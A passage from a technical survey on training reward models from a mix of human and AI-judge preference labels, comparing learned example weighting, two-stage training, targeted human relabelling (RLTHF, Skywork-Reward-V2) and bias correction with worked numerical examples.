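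The trusted objective can be something other than the Bradley–Terry loss. In one experiment, the researchers wanted a reward model whose average scores ranked language models in the same order as Arena's users did. Ordinary training gave a rank correlation of 0.541, and training directly on a smooth version of the ranking objective gave 0.325. Training with the ordinary loss, but with weights learned for the ranking objective, gave 0.625. The ranking was therefore good enough for setting the weights of individual pairs, even though it is a weak signal for updating the model on them.

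### Training on the trusted pairs or weighting with them

Trusted comparisons are expensive, and a trainer could add them to the training data instead of using them to set weights. Driss and colleagues tested both uses with 33,000 human comparisons and budgets of about 1,700 to 6,800 STEM pairs. They used all the STEM pairs for training, all for setting weights, or 250 for setting weights and the rest for training. Splitting the pairs gave the lowest test loss at every budget.

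This result is practical because 250 pairs are only 4 to 15% of those budgets. Using all the trusted pairs for weights was never the best choice, so they are also worth training on. The same researchers prove that, in a linear model, choosing training data with a trusted set can beat fine-tuning on that set. But they ran the allocation test on human data with a change of domain, and the best split of trusted pairs could differ for mixed human and Gemini labels.

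In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a 12-billion-parameter reward model that predicts ratings instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss. They learned one weight for each of five datasets, starting from weights based on the model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the labels. To avoid the long backward calculation, they trained two copies of the model, one on the weighted data and the other on the weighted data plus the trusted set. If the copy trained on the trusted set fit an example worse than the other copy, the example's weight went down.

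With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 trusted ones, DORM scored 91.5% on RewardBench. Ordinary training on all 60,000 examples scored 85.6%, so the trusted examples were more useful for setting weights than for training. Learning the weights without the special starting values gave a score of 89.4%. With 3,500 trusted examples instead of 10,000, DORM's score fell to 90.2%.

Zhang and colleagues appear to have drawn equal numbers of trusted examples from all five datasets, so a fifth of the trusted set would have come from Magpie, a synthetic dataset. During training, Magpie's weight rose from 0.22 to 0.31, while the weight of the human-labelled OpenAssistant2 fell from 0.13 to 0.07. HelpSteer2, also human-labelled, had the highest weight throughout. Human-labelled data therefore did not always get a high weight, but the synthetic examples in the trusted set may have raised Magpie's weight.

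A test with randomly flipped labels used a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters. DORM's lead over ordinary training was 2.7 points with no flips and 3.6 points with 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels flipped. Most of the lead was present without any flips, so it can't come mainly from resistance to random errors.

Zhang and colleagues used each reward model to label 40,000 pairs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set of labels with DPO. The policy trained on DORM's labels won 61.2% of comparisons against the one trained on an ordinary reward model's labels. Another reward model decided the winners, so this result doesn't show whether people would prefer the same policy.

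Learning one weight per dataset has little risk of overfitting, but it can't separate good labels from bad ones within a dataset. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, on mixtures of real and synthetic conversations, giving each conversation its own weight worked better than using coarser weights with the same trusted data and objective. This result is for fine-tuning on whole conversations, so it only indirectly supports giving each preference pair its own weight.

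### Cost and transfer to larger models

On 77,000 human comparisons with the STEM target, Driss and colleagues' method reached a loss of 0.635 after four passes and 58.3 GPU-hours. With 30,000 human and 10,000 bot comparisons, it reached 0.637 after five passes and 48.8 GPU-hours. Both runs used modest compute, but the model had only 0.5 billion parameters. DORM trained a model 24 times as large in about 166 GPU-hours, although the two studies may have used different hardware. Metagradients through long segments therefore take a lot of compute for the accuracy they provide, and a trainer would not want to compute them for a large reward model.

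Driss and colleagues avoid this by learning the weights on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and reusing them for larger models. With those weights fixed, they trained reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for a single pass over 45,000 Arena comparisons and 5,000 STEM comparisons. Both the separate weights and the linear rule beat unweighted training at every size. The linear rule also helped when they applied it to the full set of Arena comparisons, most of which it had not seen before.

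The 7-billion-parameter result concerns human labels and the STEM target. The transfer experiments with Gemini labels stopped at 1.5 billion parameters and did not include human labels. A larger model might need different weights for a mixture, because it can learn to distinguish kinds of pairs that a small model cannot.

### Weights that remove a surface cue

A trusted set can also target a known fault in the reward model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to make a reward model rely less on length and formatting. They trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs, then sampled slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fitted the data well. If copies with a low loss on a training pair also tend to have a low loss on a benchmark, giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The pair's susceptibility is the covariance between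 these two losses across the copies, with its sign reversed.

Wang and colleagues used the RM-Bench benchmark, which presents each answer in three styles, from short plain text to long text with markdown. The longer or more formatted answer is the worse one in Hard comparisons and the better one in Easy comparisons. They solved for the smallest change in the weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, then retrained the model.

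| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The new model relied less on style but was slightly less accurate overall. The researchers also used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

About 5% of the weights came out negative. The researchers replaced each with a positive weight of the same size and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. This is a practical substitute, but it doesn't give the same gradient as a negative weight.

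The method cut accuracy by 44 points on Easy comparisons involving harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the better response is a full answer and the worse one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs whose labels favoured a much longer answer over a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27 because they looked like evidence that longer responses are better. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points and kept the gain on Hard comparisons. A trainer can inspect example weights in this way more easily than a correction inside the model.

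Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The resulting weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points for one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Weights learned on one model may therefore transfer better to other sizes than to other model families.

A second version of the method set separate targets for five types of question. It gave above-average weights to pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias, but in DORM the dataset's weight fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The results most likely differ because the two trusted sets rewarded different things, so a low learned weight on an AI label doesn't by itself mean that the label is wrong.

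## Training on AI labels first and human labels second

Learning weights from a trusted set takes a lot of compute. A simpler way to give human labels more influence is to train on them last. The trainer fits the reward model to a large number of AI labels, then continues training it on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues suggested this order after pooling failed to help in their summarization experiment, and Mallen and Belrose used it in their study of cheap and expensive labels.

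The hope is that AI labels are plentiful enough to teach the distinctions most judges agree on, such as whether a response answers the question at all. The human labels then only have to correct the model where the AI judge and people differ, which should take fewer labels than training from scratch. On kinds of pairs that the human labels don't cover, the model keeps most of what it learned from the AI judge. That includes the judge's biases, unless the network represents both kinds of pairs similarly enough for the correction to carry over.

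### The human stage as an implicit weight

In the markdown example, AI labels alone lead to a reward gap of 2.20, while the human labels favour 0.85. During the human stage, the average derivative of the loss is σ(d) − 0.70. The gap therefore falls fastest at the start and slows down as it approaches 0.85. Suppose each step lowers the gap by 0.01 times this derivative. The result then depends on when training stops, and each stopping point matches one-stage training with a particular weight on the AI labels:

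| Steps on human labels | Fitted preference for A | Reward gap | Weight on each AI label with the same result in one stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | AI labels only |
| 110 | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1 (pooling) |
| 540 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1/9 |
| 1,450 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1/90 |

When training on the human labels, doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps needed for the same effect, so the learning rate times the number of steps acts as an implicit weight on those labels. The weight varies by kind of pair because the network adjusts some features more slowly than others, and it keeps more of the AI judge's bias on the slow ones.

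An explicit source weight has almost no effect in the human stage. Most trainers use a variant of the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so multiplying every loss in the stage by 9 barely changes the optimizer's steps.

The AI judge still influences the reward model after the human stage because that stage, like most reward model training, stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Stopping early can help when human labels are scarce, because it leaves the estimate between the judge's rate and a noisy human rate. If the human labels are instead placed at the end of a single run, they would hardly change the model under the many training schedules that lower the learning rate towards zero.

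*Command A*, Cohere's technical report on a language model, gives enough settings to estimate the implicit weight in a real reward model. Training started with about 4 million lower-quality pairs labeled by an ensemble of reward models. It then used about 350,000 better pairs, with labels based on the strength of human preferences, on model ensembles, or on a fixed target of 0.999 for the most trusted data. The peak learning rate fell from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, but the batch size also fell from 1,024 to 16, so the same number of pairs took 64 times as many steps. Measured roughly by peak learning rate times steps, each better pair counted about 4.8 times as much as an earlier one, which gave the better pairs about 30% of the total weight though they were only 8% of the data.

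### A direct comparison, from web search

*Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two-stage order with one-stage mixing, but for search rankers, not reward models. A ranker scores how well a passage fits a query, and training raises the scores of passages marked as useful above those of the others. With one useful passage and one other, the training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, so the training is mathematically close to that of a reward model.

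The researchers used about 491,000 queries from MS MARCO, a dataset built from Bing searches. On average, people had marked about 1.1 passages per query as relevant, while the AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B, marked 2.9. The judge found 85% of the passages that people had marked, but only 30% of its choices matched theirs. Some of its other choices may be relevant passages that nobody had marked.

The MS MARCO column gives the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100. Each query scores 1 divided by the position of the first passage that people had marked as relevant, or 0 if no such passage was in the top ten, and the mean is taken over all queries. The last column gives the average score on 14 other search datasets in NDCG@10, which rewards placing relevant passages near the top.

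| Training labels | MS MARCO | 14 other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All human labels | 38.6 | 43.1 |
| AI labels only | 35.3 | 45.3 |
| AI labels and 20% of human labels, mixed in one stage | 33.2 | – |
| AI labels, then 20% of human labels | 38.2 | 44.7 |
| AI labels, then all human labels | 39.3 | 44.2 |

With a fifth of the human labels, the two-stage ranker came within 0.4 points of the ranker trained on all of them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Mixing the labels in one stage did worse than training on AI labels alone. With all the human labels, training on AI labels first added a statistically significant 0.7 points. At the other shares tested, performance on MS MARCO kept rising with the share of human labels.

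The 5-point advantage over mixing is large, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of weight. If the mixture contained the full set of AI labels, human labels made up only about a sixth of it, with no extra weight. Giving them more weight might have recovered much of the difference. The mixture also scored below the AI labels alone, which is odd because averaging two sources should normally give a result between them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to interference between the labels. This could happen because a passage marked only by the AI counts as useful in one copy of a query and as a wrong answer in the other.

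Two other details make the benefit of the AI stage uncertain. The results tables don't include a ranker trained on only the 20% of human labels, so those labels might have done nearly as well without any AI labels. The two-stage rankers also made two passes over the AI labels and one over the human labels, while the human-only ranker made two passes in total, so some of the 0.7-point gain could come from the extra pass.

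The human stage lowered the average score on datasets other than MS MARCO from 45.3 to 44.7 with a fifth of the human labels, and to 44.2 with all of them. Both scores were still above the human-only ranker's 43.1. A trainer who tunes the human stage only on data similar to the human-labeled data would miss this drop.

Weaker AI labels in the first stage lowered the final result, but by less when many human labels followed. The researchers also tried REPLUG, which labels a passage by how probable the passage makes the known answer to the query. The ranker trained on REPLUG's labels started 1.5 points below the one trained on Qwen's direct choices. It was 1.6 points behind after training on 20% of the human labels, and 0.6 behind after training on all of them. The AI labels cost about $339 in computing, compared with an estimated $274,000 for a fifth of the human labels, so even a small benefit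 would justify buying them.

### Reward models trained in two stages

Two-stage training of reward models began before AI labels were common. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced preference model pretraining, in which the reward model learns first from comparisons derived from public websites, such as votes on Stack Exchange, and then from a smaller set of human labels collected for the purpose. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes the same sequence. The pretrained model generalised well to unfamiliar preference data, and the human stage significantly improved its performance on Qwen's own data. In the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the first stage used public preference datasets, which appear to include the AI-labelled UltraFeedback. The developers trained a separate reward model on each dataset and kept only the datasets whose reward models did well on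 internal benchmarks. In the second stage, they used human labels on responses from their own models.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic comparisons that need no judge. Its reward model, POLAR, developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and scores how closely the candidate matches the reference. In the synthetic stage, one language model writes two responses to a prompt and a second model writes one. One of the first model's responses is the reference, and its other response counts as better than the second model's response. The label therefore depends on which model wrote the response, not on its quality. The researchers used 184 models and training checkpoints to write the responses, and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR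 on 3.6 trillion tokens.

The second stage trains on human labels, which set the standard of quality. Company staff ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. Training used the best response as the reference and raised the score of the second-best above that of the worst. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this stage took only about 470 steps, at a slightly higher learning rate than the synthetic stage. The smaller 1.8-billion-parameter model's agreement with human rankings rose from 66.3% before this stage to 74.0% after it.

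Dou and colleagues also trained reward models on the human rankings alone and used each to train a policy that started from InternLM3-8B. The table gives each policy's average score on 20 benchmarks, which was 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model's training | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic comparisons, then human rankings | 62.6 | 63.2 |
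| Human rankings only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings only, no reference response | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The synthetic stage added 3.1 and 2.4 points. The researchers describe the human-only models as competitive at predicting human preferences, so the benefit appeared mainly in the policy. The larger model's synthetic stage took about 160,000 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for its human stage.

The POLAR experiment is good evidence that a reward model can learn something useful from synthetic comparisons before it sees human labels. It doesn't show that two stages are better than one, because it didn't include a model trained on both kinds of comparison together. *Command A* doesn't report such a baseline for its reward model either. POLAR's synthetic labels also don't contain an AI judge's bias toward markdown or length, so the human stage didn't have to correct that bias, as it would after ordinary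 AI labels.

### Bias that remains after fine-tuning

Driss and colleagues give a theoretical argument against relying on a second stage of training on human labels to remove an AI judge's bias. They analyse linear regression with more parameters than labels. Two features carry most of the signal, and only one of them affects the true answer. The AI labels contain an error tied to the irrelevant feature, so training on them gives that feature a false coefficient b. The remaining features are also weak and irrelevant, but there are so many that together they almost uniquely identify each example.

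In the human stage, the model sees n′ correct labels, and it can fit them in two ways. It can lower b, which also fixes its predictions on new examples, or it can use the fingerprints to correct each training example separately. Gradient descent finds the smallest overall change to the parameters that fits every label, and this change uses both. If the irrelevant feature has a variance of 1 and the weak features have a total variance of λ, the coefficient that remains is about

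b · λ / (λ + n′)

The share that remains depends on how n′ compares with λ:

| Correct human labels n′ | Share of b left, λ = 100 | Share of b left, λ = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

With 1,000 human labels and λ = 1,000, the model fits every human label perfectly but still has half of the judge's bias on new examples. The prediction error from this bias is proportional to its square, so about a quarter of the error remains. The theorem shows that the average share remaining is at least (λ / (λ + n′))², and collecting more AI labels doesn't lower this limit.

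The theorem compares this with using the same n′ human labels to select AI-labelled examples. This second method tries every subset of a fixed size and keeps the one whose fitted model best predicts the human labels. Its error falls to zero as the number of AI labels grows, even with four human labels.

Several assumptions favour selection. About half of the AI labels are exactly right, so a large clean subset exists. The procedure searches all subsets, which would be impossible with real data. The human labels contain no noise, whereas real ones do, and four noisy labels would be unreliable. The analysis also uses squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss and assumes that training continues until the model fits every human label.

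The approximation used in the theorem also applies to pooling, although the theorem itself doesn't cover it. With n AI labels and n′ human labels, pooling leaves a share n / (n + n′ + λ) of the bias that unlimited AI labels would produce. Two-stage training leaves n / (n + λ) · λ / (λ + n′), which is always smaller. With 9,000 AI labels, 1,000 human labels and λ = 1,000, the shares are 82% for pooling and 45% for two-stage training. The argument is therefore a reason to select or weight AI labels rather than fine-tune, but not a reason to return to pooling.

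In a reward model, the counterpart of λ would be how easily the network can fit a label using details specific to one pair rather than general features such as formatting. Nobody has measured this, so the percentages in the table don't transfer to reward models, but the direction of the result probably does because large reward models memorise readily. Training for a single pass limits memorisation but also stops the correction early.

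The search experiment gives weak evidence of the same effect. On 200 queries with fresh labels from GPT-4o mini, the ranker trained on Qwen's labels scored higher than the human-only ranker, by 3.8 points in mean reciprocal rank and 2.7 in NDCG@10. Further training on all the human labels reduced this lead to 1.0 and 1.6 points. The AI labels thus still influenced the ranker after hundreds of thousands of human-labelled queries, though some of that influence may be useful knowledge rather than bias. A trainer can test a reward model for leftover bias directly by comparing how often the model and humans prefer the markdown response in held-out pairs where only one response uses markdown.

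### Ordering AI labels by difficulty

A curriculum can also order comparisons by difficulty, without a stage of human labels. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs in which prompts steered one response to be good and the other bad, and ends with pairs of ordinary responses labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. As judged by GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B policies trained this way beat the base model in 92 to 95% of comparisons on three tasks, compared with 85 to 90% for conventional AI feedback. Running the same stages from hard to easy lowered the win rates to between 80 and 82%.

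## Human labels for the hard pairs, AI labels for the rest

If an AI judge is reliable on most pairs, a trainer can save human labels for the pairs it probably gets wrong. Two systems control the mix of labels this way and still train the reward model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. In RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu and colleagues collect human labels for pairs where a reward model's preference differs from the AI judge's label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses a modest set of human-verified pairs to guide AI judges on a pool of 40 million pairs.

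### RLTHF: reading the judge's mistakes from reward gaps

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers fit a reward model to those labels. For each training pair they compute the gap d, which is the reward of the response GPT-4o chose minus the reward of the other response, and they sort the pairs by d. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other labels. A negative gap means that the reward model ranks the two responses the other way, even though it was trained on that label. The method works only if the model hasn't memorised its training labels, since memorisation would make every gap positive.

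The sorted gaps form a falling curve with two sharp bends. Labels before the upper bend, the "elbow", are mostly right, and labels after the lower bend, the "knee", are often wrong. Suppose the elbow is at a gap of 3 and the knee at 0.5. Each pair then gets one of these treatments:

| Gap in favour of GPT-4o's choice | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Above 3 | Keep the AI label |
| 0.5 to 3 | Keep the AI label if the pair is far enough from the knee, otherwise leave the pair out |
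| −3 to 0.5 | People relabel pairs, starting at −3, until the round's budget runs out |
| Below −3 | Reverse the AI label without asking anyone |

The cut-off at −3 mirrors the elbow at 3. The reasoning is that if a gap of 3 is strong evidence for a label, a gap of −3 is equally strong evidence against it.

The researchers then train a new reward model on the retained AI labels and the human labels, with each human-labelled pair repeated four times. They compute new gaps and start another round. They leave out many pairs near the knee in early rounds and readmit most of them later, when the labels are cleaner.

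This process uses a random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of that quarter per round. For the dialogue dataset of 161,000 pairs, that is about 1,600 pairs per round and 9,700 after six rounds, or 6% of the full dataset. After five rounds, people have labelled a fifth of the quarter. Each of those pairs appears four times in the training data, so human labels make up at least half of it. The last reward model then labels the full dataset, and a policy trains on those labels with DPO.

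### Results and what produced them

On dialogue, the reward model's agreement with held-out labels rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on dialogue, and 5.3 times as large on summaries.

RLTHF's policies also beat those trained with AI labels alone, with the same number of human labels on random pairs, and with human labels on every pair. On dialogue, RLTHF's policy won 58.1% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model it started from, against 55.7% for human labels on every pair, the best of the three alternatives. On summaries it won 62.3%, against 60.2%. Using the weaker GPT-4o mini for the initial labels gave almost the same result on summaries (62.4%). The lead over full human labelling is about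 twice the standard error that 4,000 test prompts would give. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to leaving out noisy pairs. Another possible reason is that a single reward model labelled the whole final dataset, which makes the labels more consistent and easier for DPO to learn.

Choosing the right pairs for humans to label was not enough. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of RLTHF, which leaves out doubtful AI labels and repeats the human ones, raised agreement on dialogue from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers kept every AI label and didn't repeat the human ones, the same number of targeted human labels raised agreement only to 75.8%, about the same as five rounds with no human labels (75.7%). In a separate test, they left out doubtful AI labels but didn't repeat the human ones. Agreement rose less in early rounds and more in later ones, so leaving out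 doubtful AI labels was probably the more important step.

The comparison between RLTHF and random human labelling is weaker because the two differ in more than which pairs people labelled. The random baseline also keeps all of GPT-4o's other labels, and no reward model relabels its dataset before DPO. A fairer baseline would put randomly chosen human labels through the same repetition, filtering and relabelling.

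The "human" labels were also unusually clean because a reward model had already corrected them. Xu and colleagues explain that errors in the original labels fall on the same pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so uncorrected they would spread through later rounds. A trainer who hires annotators would face that problem. Agreement near 90% is a sign of the cleaning, since the reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels matched only 72 to 76% of the original labels on similar dialogue.

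### A consistent bias produces no warning

RLTHF looks for labels that conflict with the judge's usual pattern, so it can miss a bias that is part of that pattern. In the markdown example, where the judge prefers A 90% of the time and people prefer it 70% of the time, a reward model fitted to the judge's labels scores A 2.20 higher than B. The gap is therefore +2.20 for pairs the judge labelled A, which look safe, and −2.20 for pairs it labelled B, which go to people.

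Suppose the judge labels 90 of 100 such pairs A and 10 B, and people who review the 10 B pairs choose A in 7 of them. If the other 90 pairs keep their AI labels and each human label counts four times, the fitted preference for A is (90 + 28) / (90 + 40) = 0.91. The bias is slightly worse than it was at 0.90, even though the human labels are all correct. If the gap had been beyond the mirror point, RLTHF would have automatically reversed the 10 B labels, so that all 100 labels favored A.

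As a safeguard, the method has people check a sample, less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the labels that look most reliable. In this example, they would agree with about 70% of the labels they check, which might not look alarming.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: gold, silver and a filter

The company Skywork AI looks for errors by comparing its reward model with human labels, so it can in principle find a bias that all its AI judges share. Its researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources, most of them with responses written by language models. They curated up to a million pairs in eight rounds, each of which has these steps:

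1. Train a Bradley–Terry reward model on the silver set, which AI judges labelled, and test it on the gold set, which people verified.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve similar unverified pairs. The number is 8 if the model ranks the gold pair wrongly, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability it gives to the right response. At p = 0.6 that is four pairs, and at p = 0.9 it is one.
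3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Their combined verdicts join the silver set, and new human labels join the gold set.

The search in step 2 compares the conversation and an AI-written description of what a good answer needs. It can find more questions on a subject where the model fails, but is less suited to finding pairs whose responses differ in the same way, such as in formatting. The researchers say selecting pairs by the differences between their responses might have worked better, but would have cost too much.

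Fewer than 20 annotators verified the gold set over about nine months. At their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, well below the paper's upper limit of 500,000. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. They prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The human labels therefore cover pairs near the reward model's weak spots but exclude the ones people find hardest.

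The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through an automatic filter with no further human labels. The filter used the best reward model from the eight rounds and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. One rule kept a pair's original label if the best model agreed with it, and otherwise sent the pair to the AI judges. A stricter rule required agreement from the gold model and from either the best model or the judges. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

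A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. An experimental version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 88.6. The new model relied much less on style than the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where style favours the worse answer, it scored 86.5%, while the earlier model scored 42.1%. It also improved on the Easy comparisons. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the company's earlier dataset, the score on Hard rose but the score on Easy fell by the same amount.

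The new reward model also produced better policies. Llama-3.1-8B policies trained with it averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks of chat and instruction following, compared with 34.4 for those trained with the earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model.

### Separating human verification from AI labels

An ablation on an early version with 16 million pairs shows how much the human labels contributed. The scores are benchmark averages for reward models trained on the pairs accumulated up to that point.

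| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels, no selection | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Selected by AI judges and a reward model, no human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Same, with rejected labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Selected with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, with rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not lift the model above its starting point. By the eighth round, selecting pairs without human labels added 2.0 points over the uncurated data, and selecting them with human labels added 6.8. Reversing rejected labels added 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it, which suggests that the AI-only process was much worse at recognising wrong labels.

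A check of the automatic filter against human judgments supports this. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. When the researchers used their two earlier reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. Still, if the 86% applies to the whole set, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the 26 million labels, far more than the number of pairs people verified.

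Smaller experiments, limited to the first round, measured the effects of individual steps. Selection by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while selection by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar gold examples added 0.9 points.

But the human labelling in this process includes a good deal of AI, and most of the gain came from annotators who had help. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With AI-written guidelines for each pair, the score rose to 72.1, and with search engines and language models as well, it rose to 74.2. The three groups of pairs differed in quality by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them, so unaided human labels may have had no effect.

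Agreement with the gold labels shows a similar pattern. AI judges alone matched 75% of gold labels on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%, and AI judges guided by retrieved human-verified examples matched 93% and 84%. This test favours the guided judges somewhat, because the annotators who made the gold labels also used AI tools.

Neither system isolates the effect of label source. In RLTHF, human labels go to difficult pairs, count four times as much as AI labels, and are used with a smaller, cleaner set of AI labels. In Skywork-Reward-V2, the human-guided and AI-only versions start from the same pool but can keep different pairs and a different number of pairs. To separate these effects, a trainer could have humans and an AI label the same easy and hard pairs, then train equally large models on each of the four combinations of source and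 difficulty. Nobody has published this comparison for either system.

### Newer reward models

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that beat the 26-million-pair Skywork model without training a reward model. The system prompts an ordinary language model to write criteria for each pair and compare the responses on each criterion. It then combines the verdicts in a weighted average, calculated outside the language model. It uses about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, but only to improve the general instructions for writing criteria. With a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters as the judge, it scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, against 84.1 for the Skywork model, and averaged 89.4 against 84.3 on four benchmarks.

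The comparison leaves out Skywork's stronger experimental version, which scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2 and still leads on RM-Bench, 96.0 to 93.0. The rubric system's accuracy also depends on the size of its judge. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, it scored 75.1 on RewardBench 2, below the 78.2 of the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, although it had the higher average across the four benchmarks. A trainer also has to run the large judge on every comparison during reinforcement learning, whereas an 8-billion-parameter reward model produces a score in one pass. But a judge this accurate would leave people fewer errors to correct if it labeled the training data for such a reward model.

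Other recent projects use generative reward models, which write out a judgement instead of producing only a score. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains one on the consistency of its own judgements and reports its best results with no human-labelled training data. This doesn't directly contradict Skywork's finding that AI-only curation stalls, because the two train different kinds of model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) is closer to the Skywork recipe because it aims to stretch limited human supervision, and it matched full human supervision with far fewer resources. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) divides the sources by subject, as Constitutional AI did, using human preference data for general quality and synthetic data for safety.

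### Selection as a weight of 0 or 1

In the weighted loss Σ wᵢ · [−log σ(dᵢ)], leaving out a pair sets its weight to 0 and keeping it sets the weight to 1. RLTHF's repeated human labels have a weight of 4. Relabelling a pair changes its target, not its weight. Both systems are therefore special cases of the loss for which Driss and colleagues learn continuous weights, but they set the weights with simple rules instead of a gradient. Leaving a pair out keeps its full effect even if the network memorises its training data, whereas giving it a small weight does not.

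Keeping only the labels that agree with a reward model removes real disagreement as well as errors. If people prefer A in 70% of similar pairs and the model also favours A, the rule keeps every label for A and drops every label for B. The 70% preference becomes unanimous, and the best-fitting reward gap rises from 0.85 to infinity. Reversing the labels for B instead of dropping them has the same effect. A reward model trained this way does well on accuracy benchmarks, which check only which response gets the higher score, but a policy trained on the inflated gaps would use A's features far more than people want.

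The damage is smaller where one response is objectively better, which is true of about three quarters of Skywork's pairs, according to its own AI-written descriptions. On the rest, the filter can erase minority preferences. The researchers acknowledge that their protocol may not capture them fully.

### Targeted human labels and bias correction

Targeting also makes the human labels unsuitable for the debiased loss, which needs them on a random sample. Pairs chosen because the judge probably got them wrong will make its error look larger than it is.

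Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs in which only A has some feature, and the judge prefers A in 90% of them. In 8,000 easy pairs people prefer A 80% of the time, and in 2,000 hard pairs they prefer it 30% of the time, so the overall human rate is 70%. The reward model can't tell easy pairs from hard ones. People can label 1,000 pairs:

| Pairs that people label | Average correction | Corrected preference for A |
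| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 easy, 200 hard (as in a random sample) | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| 200 easy, 800 hard | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 hard | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| 200 easy, 800 hard, weighted by selection probability | −0.20 | 0.70 |

When humans label only the hard pairs, the correction applies an error of 0.60 to 8,000 easy pairs where the actual error is 0.10, and the model ends up preferring B.

The problem remains even if the reward model can distinguish the two groups. In the second row, hard pairs make up 80% of the correction but only 20% of the dataset. The loss implies a preference rate of −1.5 for them, so training lowers their gap without limit.

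The last row shows the estimate after dividing each correction by the probability that people would label that pair. This probability was 200 / 8,000 for easy pairs and 800 / 2,000 for hard pairs, so each labeled easy pair counts 40 times and each labeled hard pair counts 2.5 times. The weighted estimate is (8,000 × −0.10 + 2,000 × −0.60) / 10,000 = −0.20, which is correct. It is also noisier, because 200 labels now represent 8,000 pairs. If human and AI labels are independent within each group, the standard error of the correction is about 0.029, compared with 0.017 for a random sample of 1,000.

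Targeting hard pairs is still better if human labels simply replace AI labels. Replacing the labels on 1,000 hard pairs lowers the fitted preference from 0.90 to 0.84, while replacing them on 1,000 random pairs lowers it only to 0.88. Which pairs people should label therefore depends on whether the trainer wants to correct the labels on those pairs or measure the judge's errors on all the others.

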